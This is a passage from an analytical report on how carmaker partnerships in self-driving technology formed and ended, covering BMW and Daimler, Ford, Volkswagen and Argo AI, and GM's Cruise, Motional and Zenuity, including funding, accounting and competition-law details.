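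The trade press suggested other causes. Just Auto emphasised that Covid-19 had made carmakers concentrate on their balance sheets, and pointed out that self-driving might become the feature that distinguishes one luxury brand from another. Its writer guessed that the engineers "may not have relished" sharing hard-won innovations with a major rival. Schmitt had made a similar complaint a decade earlier, comparing meetings between the two companies' engineers to talks between North and South Korea. He had worked in advertising for years, with Volkswagen as his most important client, and his evidence was gossip that he attributed to people who had attended the meetings. Such rivalry may have slowed the merging of the teams, but neither company said so.

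Expectations for the technology were falling too. Simon Wright, industry editor at The Economist, said in CarExpert's *BMW and Daimler have put their co-operation on autonomous vehicles* (2020) that much of the hype around autonomous vehicles had already faded and that they were probably decades away. Waymo's robotaxis have since proved him wrong in the cities where they operate. His pessimism was also less relevant to BMW and Daimler, which were mainly working on motorway driving in private cars. Neither company said it had lost faith in the technology, and Mercedes-Benz was about to make another large commitment to it.

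### What rivals may discuss

The companies did not explain why their experts had to wait for a signature. Secrecy might explain it, since neither would want to show its roadmap to a rival that could still back out. Competition law is the other likely reason, and in early 2019 both companies had more reason than usual to worry about it.

EU law prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, including agreements that limit technical development. Exchanging information can also be illegal. If BMW learns what Mercedes will offer in 2024, for example, it may decide that it can safely offer less. A 2010 regulation, still in force in 2019, exempted research and development agreements that met certain conditions, and the European Commission replaced it with a revised version in 2023. But an exemption for agreements is of limited help to engineers who want to compare roadmaps before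 there is an agreement. Companies planning a merger sometimes avoid a similar problem by using a "clean team", a small group that sees both sides' confidential information but takes no part in commercial decisions. If BMW and Daimler had used one, they might have discovered the integration cost before they announced the alliance.

The case Daimler had set off concerned diesel cars. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Removing more nitrogen oxides uses more AdBlue, so the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, met regularly to discuss the technology. The European Commission found that from June 2009 to October 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and on the distance a car could travel between refills, and shared estimates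 of average AdBlue consumption. They avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

On 8 July 2021 the Commission imposed fines of €875 million. Volkswagen agreed to pay about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to Euronews' *EU fines German car makers €875 million for colluding* (2021). Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before treated collusion on technical development alone, without price-fixing or customer sharing, as a cartel. BMW complained that this was uncharted legal territory. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*, arguing that they had never carried out the agreement didn't help the carmakers, because making it was already an infringement.

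The investigation overlapped with the self-driving talks. Officials had inspected the companies' premises in October 2017 and opened a formal investigation in September 2018. On 5 April 2019, five weeks after the memorandum and three months before the contract, the Commission sent the carmakers its formal charges. The charges also covered particle filters for petrol cars, but the Commission later dropped that part for lack of evidence. So while BMW and Daimler were negotiating, they did not know which of their engineers' past meetings had been illegal. Their lawyers were probably cautious.

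Because the decision was new, the European Commission's competition department sent the carmakers a letter listing joint work that it saw no reason to investigate further (*Case AT.40178*, 2021).

| Joint work on emissions cleaning | Why the department accepted it |
|---|---|
| A software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each carmaker supplied the data for its own models, and the shared software did not appear to make cleaning less effective |
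| A focus on liquid SCR systems | Each carmaker could still develop and sell other technologies |
| Minimum quality requirements for parts | Each carmaker could set stricter requirements |
| A standard AdBlue filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, which cut costs |
| Planning the supply of AdBlue | The companies shared data on expected demand only in anonymous, combined form |

The BMW–Daimler contract, signed two years before the letter, has several of the same features. Each company was to put the shared technology into its own cars, and each could keep working with other partners. The legal risk would have come from agreeing on how good the product should be, for instance by setting a maximum speed at which either company's cars could drive themselves. Ashurst, a law firm, quotes the Commission's Margrethe Vestager as saying that the rules do not prevent rivals from cooperating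 on research when this helps competition.

To keep competing under these safeguards, each partner must keep its own adaptation teams, supplier relationships and product plans. A full merger would remove these costs, among others. Rivals can therefore expect to save less from joint development than companies that do not compete.

There is no good evidence that the emissions case ended the alliance. Neither company gave it as a reason, and Hammerschmidt's and Just Auto's reports on the hold do not mention it. Daimler's disclosure had damaged trust in 2017, but the companies still signed a contract two years later. At most, the case could explain why they learned so late what merging their programmes would cost.

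### New partners

Markus Schäfer, Daimler's head of research, said in the hold announcement that Mercedes-Benz was "sounding out other possibilities with partners outside the automotive sector". Four days later, on 23 June 2020, Mercedes-Benz and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a plan to develop a computing architecture for the whole next generation of Mercedes cars. Deals of that size usually take more than four days to negotiate, so Mercedes was almost certainly well into the talks when it described the hold as a matter of expense and timing. It was still interested in joint development, and the economic conditions of 2020 didn't stop it from starting a new project.

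The project's scope also overlapped heavily with what Mercedes had planned to build with BMW, and the target date was about the same. Butcher's *BMW and Mercedes halt joint CAV development* (2020) reported that Nvidia and Mercedes would jointly develop Level 2 and Level 3 functions and automated parking up to Level 4. The system would run on Orin, a new Nvidia chip, and would initially automate regular journeys from one address to another. Owners could buy further functions through software updates. CleanTechnica's *Mercedes-Benz & Nvidia Partner On Autonomous Driving* (2020) gave late 2024 as the expected date for the first functions. Its writer, a Tesla owner, thought this might be too late, because his own car already did most of what the two companies had described.

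Unlike BMW, Nvidia had no cars of its own to protect, and it supplied both a chip and the software to run on it. Mercedes still had to fit its cars to Nvidia's design, but it did not have to reconcile that design with another carmaker's sensors, suppliers and launch plans.

The project took longer than planned. The first Mercedes built on the new architecture, the CLA, went on sale in 2025 with Level 2 driving software from Nvidia. Meanwhile, Mercedes had continued with its own Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, which German customers could buy from 2022.

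BMW stayed with its existing platform for a while, but that programme slipped too. The iNEXT reached customers in 2021 as the iX, without the promised Level 3. BMW first offered Level 3 in the 7 Series in 2024, the year it had hoped to launch the joint system with Daimler. BMW had already announced in March 2022 that it would develop its next generation of automated driving with the American chipmaker Qualcomm and with Arriver, a software business that came from Veoneer, the former co-owner of Zenuity. Their system first appeared in the iX3 in 2025, and Qualcomm can sell it to other carmakers. BMW and Daimler had wanted to license their own results in the same way.

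BMW and Mercedes thus each continued to share the work, but with a chip company instead of a rival carmaker. It is therefore unlikely that they parted simply because automated driving had become too expensive or too uncertain to pursue. Having to merge two existing programmes, and perhaps the rivalry between the two companies, explains more of the breakup.

If BMW and Daimler had stayed together until 2024, they might not have done better commercially. They would have shared the cost of the alliance's main new product, automated motorway driving in private cars, but too few of their customers wanted to buy it. By early 2026 both companies were shelving their Level 3 motorway systems.

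## Ford, Volkswagen and Argo AI: owning a developer together

Eight days after BMW and Daimler signed their contract in July 2019, Ford and Volkswagen announced that they would share Argo. They were rivals too, and each already had self-driving engineers. They had Argo, a separate company, build the system and became its equal owners instead of trying to merge their own departments. That spared them most of the integration problems that BMW and Daimler ran into. Argo later ran cars without drivers on city streets, but it closed less than two and a half years after Volkswagen's investment went through.

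### One developer for two carmakers

Brian Salesky and Peter Rander founded Argo in late 2016, and Ford committed $1 billion to it the following February. Ford planned to spend $4 billion on driverless vehicles through 2023, including the money for Argo, according to its *Annual Report 2018*. The other $3 billion presumably had to cover what a driverless service needs besides its software, such as vehicles, depots and people to run the fleet.

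Volkswagen's investment in Argo was worth $2.6 billion, including its self-driving subsidiary, Autonomous Intelligent Driving (AID), which the partners valued at $1.6 billion. Volkswagen had launched AID in 2017 to develop self-driving technology for the whole group. Argo made AID's Munich offices its European headquarters, and its workforce grew to more than 1,000. The Munich engineers, who had been building a system for Volkswagen, now worked for Argo, on its system and under its managers.

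At Argo, one management chose the sensors, chip and interfaces, whereas BMW and Daimler had to agree on them as equals, each with a working system and cars to launch. Volkswagen gave up its own programme, AID, in favour of Ford's. It probably found this easier to accept because AID was only two years old and had nothing on sale.

Joint ownership did not eliminate the work of integration. Volkswagen probably gave up much of the software that its Munich team had written, and if so, the $1.6 billion mainly paid for people. Argo also had to fit one system to two makers' vehicles and make it work in both American and European traffic. Ford (2020) presented this as a strength, because no other system had plans for commercial service on both continents and a larger market would spread the cost. But it also meant more work for Argo, which did not yet have a business on either continent.

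After the deal Ford and Volkswagen each held about 39 per cent of Argo, according to Quartz, and the ride-hailing company Lyft later held 2.5 per cent. The remaining stake, roughly a fifth, was largely for employees. By 2022 Argo had about 2,000 employees, and its cars were carrying staff without a driver in some American cities. *Ford CEO gives insight into Argo AI's shutdown* (Wessling, 2022) also lists robotaxi rides with Lyft in Miami and Austin and grocery deliveries for Walmart. In Hamburg, Argo and Volkswagen planned to open a self-driving ride-pooling service by 2025.

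These were pilot services, and Argo still depended on its owners for funding. In July 2022 it laid off 150 people and closed its Washington DC operation, calling the cuts "prudent adjustments". It announced the Austin service with Lyft about two months later, and a month after that the company was shutting down.

### What Ford and Volkswagen gained and lost

The largest figures in the two owners' accounts are not cash, and they give a misleading picture of who lost what.

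Until June 2020 Ford controlled Argo and treated it as a subsidiary. Argo's spending reduced Ford's profit as it occurred, and Ford's books did not show what Argo might sell for. When Volkswagen became an equal owner, Ford lost control of Argo and revalued its remaining stake at fair value, an estimate of the market price. In its filing for the third quarter of 2022, Ford listed a shareholding worth $2.4 billion, preferred shares worth $400 million, and $500 million from Volkswagen for some of its Argo shares, a total of $3.3 billion. Ford recorded a pre-tax gain of $3.5 billion, which implies that Argo's value on its books had been roughly negative $0.2 billion, probably because Ford had already charged Argo's research costs against its profits.

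The pandemic closed Ford's factories for weeks in the second quarter of 2020. Ford still reported net income of $1.1 billion, but it would have made a loss without the Argo gain. The Drive's *Ford's $1.9 Billion Q2 Loss Is Somehow Good News* called it fair to say that the investment was already paying off. On paper it was, but only $500 million of the gain was money from a buyer.

The gain rested on a valuation of about $7.5 billion for all of Argo. Ford and Volkswagen had negotiated the terms with each other, and part of Volkswagen's payment was its subsidiary AID, which also had to be valued. AID was valued at $1.6 billion and had a little over 200 employees, so its price was just under $8 million per employee. Argo had a little over 1,000 employees, and its price was just under $7.5 million per employee. A high price for one company supported a high price for the other, and neither had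 meaningful sales to check its price against.

At that valuation, Ford's stake was worth about $2.9 billion (0.39 × $7.5 billion). On 26 October 2022, Ford announced an impairment of $2.7 billion, more than nine-tenths of that implied value. The stake remained on Ford's books at $64 million, mostly Ford's share of the cash Argo would have left after meeting its obligations. The charge pushed Ford to a net loss of $827 million for the quarter.

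Ford had spent far less than the $2.7 billion impairment. It had invested $1 billion and received $500 million from Volkswagen, leaving it about $500 million out of pocket, a figure CBS News reported alongside the impairment. Most of the impairment was a reversal of the gain Ford had booked two years before.

Two days later Volkswagen reported a non-cash impairment of €1.9 billion. Euros and dollars were then worth about the same, so the two owners took very different charges on equal stakes. An impairment reduces the value at which an owner has recorded its stake, and that value depends on how and when the owner acquired it.

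| | Ford | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|
| Cash promised to Argo | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Other contribution | None | AID, valued at $1.6 billion |
| Payment for Ford's shares | Received $500 million | Paid $500 million |
| Final stake | About 39% | About 39% |
| Impairment in 2022 | $2.7 billion | €1.9 billion |
| Net cash spent | About $500 million | Up to $1.5 billion |

Volkswagen's cash figure is an upper limit because the company declined to say how much of its promised funding it had paid. If Volkswagen paid in full, it spent three times as much cash as Ford and also gave up its own developer. Ford, which had been an investor in Argo for three years longer, lost less because it had sold some of its shares when expectations were high.

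### Why Ford stopped paying

Ford's explanation was that Level 4 would take much longer to become profitable than it had expected. According to a photo caption in Bloomberg's *Ford, VW Shut Self-Driving Joint Venture Argo AI in Surprise Move* (2022), Ford had expected to run Argo's system in a "money-making business" by 2021. In October 2022 its finance chief, John Lawler, told investors that profitable operation at scale was more than five years away. The goal was therefore further off than in 2017, when Ford had expected to reach it in four years.

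Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that the industry had spent an estimated $100 billion on Level 4 and that "no one has defined a profitable business model at scale". He no longer expected a sudden "aha moment" and thought Level 4 would need breakthroughs in cheap and reliable sensors, in software that could run on a modest computer without limiting an electric car, and in neural networks that drive more safely than people do in complicated cities. Doug Field, who ran the company's technology development, called a robotaxi for dense cities "harder than putting a man on the moon".

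On the same call, Ford (2022) reported $32 billion of cash, and Lawler said that the company was not short of capital. He described a choice between a business with sizeable returns soon and one with returns much later. Lienert and White (2022), in *Ford reports net loss on decision to shift spending from Argo AI*, put more weight on the cost of moving to electric cars, which was forcing carmakers to make hard choices. Both accounts can be true, because a company with ample cash can still decide that electric cars and driver assistance are better uses for its money.

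Farley told an analyst that the investment needed outside the technology was a big factor in Ford's thinking. He said a winning Level 4 business would also need maps, fleets and a service for passengers, and would have to cope with bad weather. This fits the 2018 budget, in which Argo was only a quarter of the total. Volkswagen's arrival had halved Ford's future spending on Argo but did little to reduce the rest, since each carmaker was to develop its own vehicles and business.

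Field also said that the scarce resource was good engineers, not capital. Ford wanted Argo's people to work on driver assistance. It already sold BlueCruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways while a camera watches their eyes, and it planned to develop this into a Level 3 system and sell it to millions of existing customers. Ford presented the change as a different route to Level 4, arguing in its filing that the work on driver assistance would eventually be essential for making Level 4 profitable.

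When asked whether rivals who believed they were close to a working system were mistaken, Farley said that Ford's position in the race had mattered less than its confidence in its own software and engineers. In Ford's press statement he added that "we won't necessarily have to create that technology ourselves." Ford's outside option had changed since 2017, when carmakers feared that a company without its own driverless technology would become irrelevant. By 2022 Ford expected to be able to buy the technology.

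### No new investor and a partner that followed

Argo was considering a stock market listing in 2021, about eighteen months before it closed. Ford says it approached outsiders in the third quarter of 2022 to see whether anyone would buy Argo or parts of its technology, and Farley said on the earnings call that Ford had also explored partnerships and funding. Argo could not attract new investors, which Ford attributed to the time and capital that Level 4 still needed and to the state of the economy.

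2022 was a poor year to find a buyer for a stake in a self-driving company. Naughton and Raymunt (2022), in *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*, noted that shares in Aurora, a self-driving company that had once supplied Volkswagen, had fallen by about 80 per cent that year, and that Intel had listed Mobileye at less than half of the $50 billion it reportedly wanted. An owner that loses faith in a company for its own reasons can often sell to someone more hopeful. When expectations fall across a whole industry, the likely buyers lose faith too, so the stake is hard to sell just when the owner most wants to sell it.

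Ford also considered using pieces of Argo's technology and concluded that the cost of integrating them into other systems would be "prohibitive". Argo had avoided most of the integration cost by building one complete system under one management, but the parts of such a system fit together so closely that they are hard to use elsewhere. Ford faced the integration cost at the end, when it tried to salvage some of the technology, rather than at the start of the alliance as BMW and Daimler had.

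Potential buyers also had reason to hesitate because much of Argo's value lay in its employees, and anyone could offer them jobs without buying the company. Ford and Volkswagen both made such offers.

Volkswagen's part in the decision is less clear. Naughton and Raymunt reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Ford's decision led Volkswagen to leave as well, and WardsAuto attributed the same account to Ford officials. Volkswagen said it was consolidating its development partnerships, and its new chief executive, Oliver Blume, said that "focus and speed count". Earlier that month the group had announced a €2.4 billion deal with Horizon Robotics, a Chinese maker of computing systems for cars, and it had been developing driver assistance with Bosch since January. It may therefore already have been moving away from Argo.

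Volkswagen would have had good reason to follow Ford even if it had been content with Argo. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing the system would cost $4 billion and that each owner expected to earn $3 billion from it. If they split the cost, each comes out $1 billion ahead. If Ford leaves, Volkswagen has to pay $4 billion to earn $3 billion, so it does better to stop even though its view of the technology has not changed. Owning the system without a rival might raise Volkswagen's earnings, but they would have to exceed $4 billion to justify continuing. A jointly owned developer can therefore close because only one of its owners changed its expectations.

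BMW and Daimler were less exposed to this because each had kept its own programme and could return to it. Volkswagen had put its Level 4 developer into Argo, but it still had other partners and did not give up on driverless vehicles. It confirmed the Hamburg service for 2025 and said that its commercial vehicles division would build it with an unnamed existing partner. So Volkswagen disagreed with Ford about whether to pursue Level 4 soon, but agreed that Argo was not the way to do it.

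### Where the engineers and the technology went

Everyone at Argo was to receive a severance package with insurance and a bonus, even those who moved to one of the owners, and people who lost their jobs received extra pay. Farley said that Ford would take several hundred of them. In March 2023 Ford put these engineers into a new, wholly owned subsidiary called Latitude AI, which started with about 550 employees, most of them from Argo. Latitude worked on driver assistance, beginning with technology that would let people take their eyes off the road on motorways. Ford had owned 39 per cent of a company with 2,000 staff. It now owned all of one with about a quarter as many, and no longer needed a partner's agreement to decide what the staff worked on.

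In Hamburg, Volkswagen ended up working with Mobileye, which supplies the driving system for the automated version of Volkswagen's ID. Buzz van. The arrangement is closer to a supply deal than to joint ownership, so Volkswagen no longer has to pay a developer's whole payroll. The change did not put the project back on schedule, and in 2025 the Hamburg vans still had safety drivers.

Salesky and Rander, with Argo's former technology chief Brett Browning, set up a company called Stack AV in 2023 to develop self-driving lorries, with backing from the Japanese investor SoftBank. When Argo closed, WardsAuto had reported that its officials had recently acknowledged in private that commercial trucks were the most promising use for the technology. Motorway freight needs fewer kinds of manoeuvre than city taxi work, and the customer saves a driver's wages on long journeys. If that report is right,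 some of Argo's managers had lost confidence in its main market before its owners closed the company.

### Ford's forecast four years later

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week, up from the roughly 50,000 Waymo had reported in May 2024. The city driving that Field compared with a moon landing is now an everyday service. Ford's view that driverless cars in complicated cities still awaited major breakthroughs therefore looks badly wrong. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had. The cars still have weaknesses, and in November 2026 Waymo paused its motorway rides after several cars drove into a construction closure.

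Part of Ford's mistake was thinking about the problem like a carmaker. Two of Farley's three breakthroughs, cheap sensors and software that runs on modest computers, matter most to a company that wants Level 4 in cars it sells to the public. A robotaxi works all day, so its operator can spread the price of expensive sensors and computers over thousands of fares. Waymo also reached Level 4 without first selling driver assistance, which Ford had called essential to making Level 4 profitable.

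Ford's forecast has held up better on profit so far, though its "more than five years" from October 2022 does not end until after October 2027. Alphabet reports Waymo's results within a group of newer businesses that lost billions of dollars in 2025. Assuming an average fare of $20, half a million rides a week bring in about $520 million a year. Waymo raised about thirty times that, $16 billion, in a single funding round announced in February 2026. Waymo may well become very profitable as it grows, and its investors evidently expect it to, but it has taken far more money than Ford and Volkswagen ever put into Argo.

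A third question is whether Ford was right about its own returns. Waymo's success doesn't settle this, because Ford owned 39 per cent of Argo and none of Waymo. Ford's expected returns depended on how likely Argo was to succeed, what Ford's share would then be worth, and how much Ford would have to pay in the meantime.

Waymo's latest valuation gives a generous estimate of what Ford's stake in Argo could have become worth. The February 2026 round valued Waymo at $126 billion, and a 39 per cent stake like Ford's would be worth about $49 billion at that price. Suppose that Argo could have reached the same position with another $10 billion and that Ford had paid half. Ford would have broken even with about a one in ten chance of success, since a tenth of $49 billion is roughly the $5 billion it would have spent. If Argo had needed $30 billion, the chance would have had to be about three in ten.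 Ford would have needed better odds than these in both cases, because it would have waited years for the money and a second robotaxi company would probably be worth less than the first.

Outside investors declined to invest in Argo in 2022, although they were pessimistic about the whole industry and, judging by Waymo, too pessimistic. The most useful comparison is GM, which was increasing its spending on Cruise when Ford left Argo and expected $1 billion of revenue from it in 2025. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Cruise's failure does not prove that Argo would have failed too, but it makes a three-in-ten chance of success look optimistic for a company in Argo's position. Ford was probably right to stop funding Argo, though it was wrong about how soon somebody would make the technology work.

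The return on the money Ford moved to driver assistance is harder to defend. In 2022 Ford expected Level 3, or eyes-off, driving to arrive with its second generation of electric cars, between 2023 and 2025. It later cancelled several of those cars, and in January 2026 it said its first eyes-off system would arrive in 2028. By then BMW and Mercedes-Benz were shelving their own eyes-off systems for lack of demand.

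## Control of funding at Cruise, Motional and Zenuity

When Ford stopped funding Argo, Volkswagen chose not to take over the full cost. At three other jointly owned developers, one of the owners also changed its mind about funding. GM ended Cruise's robotaxi business and left Honda with almost nothing, Hyundai took over Motional when Aptiv stopped funding it, and Volvo Cars and Veoneer divided Zenuity between them.

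Investors in such companies protect themselves partly through control rights, such as the power to appoint directors, veto decisions or sell their shares freely. They can also use staged funding, paying in instalments and reconsidering before each one. This limits what they can lose, but it doesn't let them keep the company going if a larger owner gives up.

The outcome then depends on how much the remaining owner values the technology. In the invented Argo example, the remaining owner stopped because finishing the system would cost it $4 billion and earn it only $3 billion. An owner that expected to earn $5 billion would gain $1 billion after paying the whole cost, so it might pay up to $1 billion for the departing owner's shares.

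### Cruise

In October 2018, Honda bought 5.7 per cent of Cruise for $750 million and promised a further $2 billion over twelve years. According to General Motors' *Form 8-K* (2018), a notice to American investors of a major event, most of the $2 billion was an annual fee to Cruise, and the rest was Honda's share of the cost of developing parts for a new driverless vehicle.

Honda got few control rights in return:

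- It could send one observer to Cruise's board, but no voting director.
- It could veto changes to the company's operating agreement only if they would do its own class of shares material and disproportionate harm.
- For at least seven years, it could not sell its shares to an outsider without the consent of GM and Cruise's board.
- If either side ended certain commercial agreements between them, GM or Cruise could buy all of Honda's shares at a fair market value set by independent appraisers.

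Kogut's theory treats a joint venture as an option to buy out the partner if the market grows. GM held that option at Cruise. The filing describes no such right for Honda, which had paid for a share of the profits and a role in the project but could not take over the project.

The Japanese investor SoftBank had also agreed to fund Cruise in stages, with $1.35 billion due once the cars were ready for commercial service. In March 2022 GM bought SoftBank's shares in Cruise for $2.1 billion and made the $1.35 billion investment itself, according to General Motors' *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2024. GM thus increased its stake in Cruise seven months before Ford gave up on Argo.

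Honda helped to develop the Origin, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. In January 2021, Honda (2021) announced that it aimed to use the Origin for a driverless service in Japan. On 19 October 2023, Honda (2023) said that the three companies would set up a joint venture in the first half of 2024 and start the service in early 2026.

By then Cruise was already in serious trouble. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and thrown her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. The collision led California to suspend Cruise's operating permits, as KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* recounts. The suspension came five days after Honda's announcement. Cruise then paused all of its driving in the United States, and it later admitted to submitting a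 false report about the accident to a federal agency.

The fines and penalties came to about $2.1 million, but the disruption cost far more. Cruise recorded restructuring charges of $529 million in 2023. In June 2024 it delayed the Origin indefinitely and recorded another $631 million. The delay left Honda's Japanese service without its vehicle, and the partners had meant to found the company that would run the service by that same month.

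On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. General Motors' *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024) cites the time and money needed to expand the business and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market". GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year. The announcement was a surprise because GM's executives had insisted for more than a year that they were still committed to Cruise, as Mathews (2024) reported in Fortune.

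GM did not name the crash as a reason, and it kept funding Cruise for fourteen months afterwards. But the crash probably still contributed, because Cruise lost most of a year of driving while Waymo expanded, which helped make the market as competitive as GM said it was.

Honda could not realistically have replaced GM's money. Cruise lost $2.7 billion in 2023, before restructuring charges and other one-off items. Honda's promised contribution averaged about $170 million a year, or 6 per cent of that loss. Two days after GM's announcement, *Honda to pull out of robotaxi partnership with GM* (Youd, 2024) reported that Honda was leaving as well.

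Honda recovered almost none of its $750 million. General Motors reported that in December 2024 it bought Cruise's Class E shares, which Cruise had created for Honda, for "an insignificant amount". Honda may have lost more than $750 million, since TipRanks, citing Nikkei Asia, put its total investment in Cruise at $852 million. GM also bought other investors' preferred shares for an insignificant amount that month, although it had paid SoftBank $2.1 billion for preferred shares less than three years earlier.

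The appraisal clause could not have helped Honda much. It protected Honda against GM underpaying for a valuable company, but Cruise lost most of its value when GM decided to stop funding it. Honda also could not have sold earlier without GM's consent, because the seven-year limit ran until October 2025.

The staged payments worked better for Honda. If it paid the $2 billion in equal yearly amounts, about $1 billion was still unpaid when GM stopped. This is a rough estimate because Honda did not publish the payment schedule, but it probably saved more on the instalments than it lost on the shares.

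GM kept the technology and the engineers it wanted. In February 2025 it bought out the last minority shareholders and combined Cruise's technical team with its own, according to General Motors' *Form 10-K* (2026). Cruise laid off about half of its staff the same month. The remaining engineers now work on automated driving for private cars, building on Super Cruise, GM's hands-free driver assistance system. GM's summary of its 2018 agreements with Honda mentions no licence that would have let Honda continue with the technology alone.

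### Motional

Hyundai and Aptiv had each owned half of Motional since March 2020. Hyundai, which had put in mostly cash, wanted to build and sell driverless cars, while Aptiv, the supplier that had provided the technology, needed other companies to buy the system.

Hyundai and Aptiv had expected a production-ready system in 2022. By early 2024 Motional was running robotaxis in Las Vegas through Uber, Lyft and Via, but with a person behind the wheel. It had also postponed the commercial launch of its Hyundai Ioniq 5 robotaxi from the end of 2023 to 2024, according to KED Global.

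Aptiv's chief executive, Kevin Clark, then told investors that Aptiv would put no more capital into Motional and wanted to reduce its stake. He said Motional was still making technical progress, but hardware costs made robotaxis hard to sell to ride-hailing services. Aptiv had forecast that its share of Motional's losses would be about $340 million in 2024, according to The Robot Report. Since Aptiv owned half of Motional, the company was probably losing close to $700 million a year.

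In February 2024, Carlson and Hazarika, two analysts at S&P Global, raised the possibility that Hyundai could let Motional close. They asked whether Motional now had a competitor inside the group, since Hyundai had bought another self-driving software company, 42dot. But they thought carmakers had a strong interest in owning the technology, because carmakers deal directly with the people who use it.

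Hyundai decided to pay, and the partners restructured Motional in May 2024:

1. Hyundai Motor, Kia and the parts maker Hyundai Mobis, all members of the same group, invested $475 million in new shares, as described in Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Hyundai Motor Group on Acquisition of Majority Interest in Motional* (2024).
2. The group bought a further 11 per cent of Motional from Aptiv for $448 million.
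3. Aptiv exchanged another 21 per cent for preferred shares, which usually rank ahead of common shares if a company is sold or closed.

Aptiv (2024) reported that its stake in Motional's common shares fell from 50 to 15 per cent, leaving Hyundai with 85 per cent. Gomes (2024) noted in *Aptiv to lower equity interest in joint venture with Hyundai* that Aptiv also no longer had to provide any funding.

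Hyundai paid a generous price. Paying $448 million for 11 per cent of Motional valued the company at about $4.1 billion, slightly more than the partners' 2019 valuation of $4 billion. In the meantime, Motional had missed its launch dates, Argo had closed and Cruise had stopped most of its driving. No outside buyer helped set the price. Hyundai probably agreed to it because it wanted control and could get it quickly only with Aptiv's agreement.

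Aptiv therefore did far better than Honda. Aptiv refused to put more money into Motional, yet it received $448 million in cash and kept a minority stake in case Motional succeeds. In 2024 it recorded a net gain of $605 million on its jointly owned companies, mainly from the Motional deal, according to Quartz. Honda, which had not asked to leave Cruise, got almost nothing. The main difference was that Aptiv's partner still wanted the technology, while Honda's partner did not want the robotaxi business.

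Motional stayed intact and kept its technology, but it laid off about 550 people, roughly two-fifths of its staff, in May 2024. It also delayed its driverless launch. In January 2026 it was aiming to start a driverless service in Las Vegas by the end of that year, about four years after the partners had first expected a finished system. Hyundai saved the company but may regret the purchase, because it now owns most of a developer that is far behind Waymo.

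### Zenuity

Zenuity's equal owners, Volvo Cars and Veoneer, were a carmaker and a supplier, like Hyundai and Aptiv. Zenuity worked on both driver assistance, which Veoneer could sell to many carmakers straight away, and unsupervised driving, which Volvo wanted for its own cars.

In 2019 the owners began a strategic review of Zenuity, partly because they expected self-driving cars to become widespread later than they had thought, according to TimesLIVE's *Veoneer and Volvo Cars to split Zenuity software joint venture* (2020). Veoneer had a product to sell in the meantime, but an owner paying for unsupervised driving would have to wait longer for any return. Neither wanted to give up its own half of the work, so they agreed in April 2020 to divide the company.

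Autovista24's *Volvo and Veoneer to split Zenuity joint venture* reported that more than 200 Zenuity employees would join Veoneer. According to Just Auto, Volvo put its part of Zenuity into a wholly owned company, which would first develop technology for Volvo's next generation of cars, including a motorway system called Highway Pilot.

The owners could divide Zenuity fairly easily because both kept access to all of its software. Only the engineers had to go to one owner or the other, and most of them could stay where they were because the split was by site. Veoneer received a one-time payment of about $15 million, according to Gardner Business Media's *Volvo, Veoneer to Split Zenuity Software JV*. That was a small sum compared with what Hyundai paid Aptiv.

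The division ended the saving that had justified a joint company, because each owner now had to pay its own team to maintain and improve software that began as the same code. Veoneer's part of the work may eventually have reached other carmakers, since its driver assistance software business became Arriver, which helped develop BMW's latest system.

### How much the ownership shares explain

| | Cruise | Motional | Zenuity |
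|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership before the change | GM about 90%; Honda bought 5.7% in 2018 | Hyundai 50%, Aptiv 50% | Volvo Cars 50%, Veoneer 50% |
| Trigger | GM judged robotaxis too slow and costly to expand, after the 2023 crash | Aptiv judged robotaxi hardware too expensive | Both owners expected self-driving to arrive later |
| Funding still promised | Perhaps $1 billion from Honda, which it then did not have to pay | None from Aptiv; $475 million of new money from Hyundai | None to a joint company; each owner funds its own part |
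| Payment to the other owner | Almost nothing to Honda | $448 million to Aptiv | About $15 million to Veoneer |
| Engineers | About half laid off, the rest moved into GM | Stayed at Motional, after large layoffs | Divided between the owners by site |
| Intellectual property | GM | Motional, under Hyundai's control | Both owners have access |

All three partnerships changed because expectations shifted, but that shift did not determine how the partners parted. GM could end Cruise's robotaxi work without Honda's agreement. Aptiv could stop its own payments but could not close Motional while Hyundai was willing to fund it. Volvo and Veoneer wanted different parts of Zenuity, so both could leave with something useful.

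Motional, Zenuity and Argo all had equal owners, but Motional ended in a buyout, Zenuity in a division and Argo in a closure. The split of shares matters less to the outcome than whether another owner wants the technology enough to pay for all of it, or can use part of it.

Majority control probably didn't decide whether Cruise survived either. If Honda had owned half, it could have objected to GM's decision, but it would still have needed to find more than $2 billion a year to replace GM's money. Stronger rights would more likely have changed what Honda left with. It might have negotiated a licence to the software, as Veoneer did, or a higher price for its shares. GM had reason to refuse a licence because Honda sells cars to many of the same buyers, whereas Volvo and Veoneer hardly competed. GM and Honda were the only direct competitors among the three pairs, so these cases can't separate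 the effect of rivalry from the effect of unequal shares.

These cases also can't show that control rights caused the outcomes, because the partners chose those rights themselves. Honda may have accepted a small stake and an observer's seat because it was less committed to robotaxis than Hyundai, which paid for half of Motional at the start. If so, the same difference in commitment explains both the size of each company's stake and what it did when its partner changed course. Market conditions also differed. Volvo and Veoneer separated in 2020, when Volkswagen was still buying into Argo, and GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in 2024, when Waymo already had a large lead. Isolating the effect of control would require pairs of companies with similar commitment and different contracts, and too few carmakers have jointly owned a self-driving developer to provide them.

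## Leaving for a better alternative

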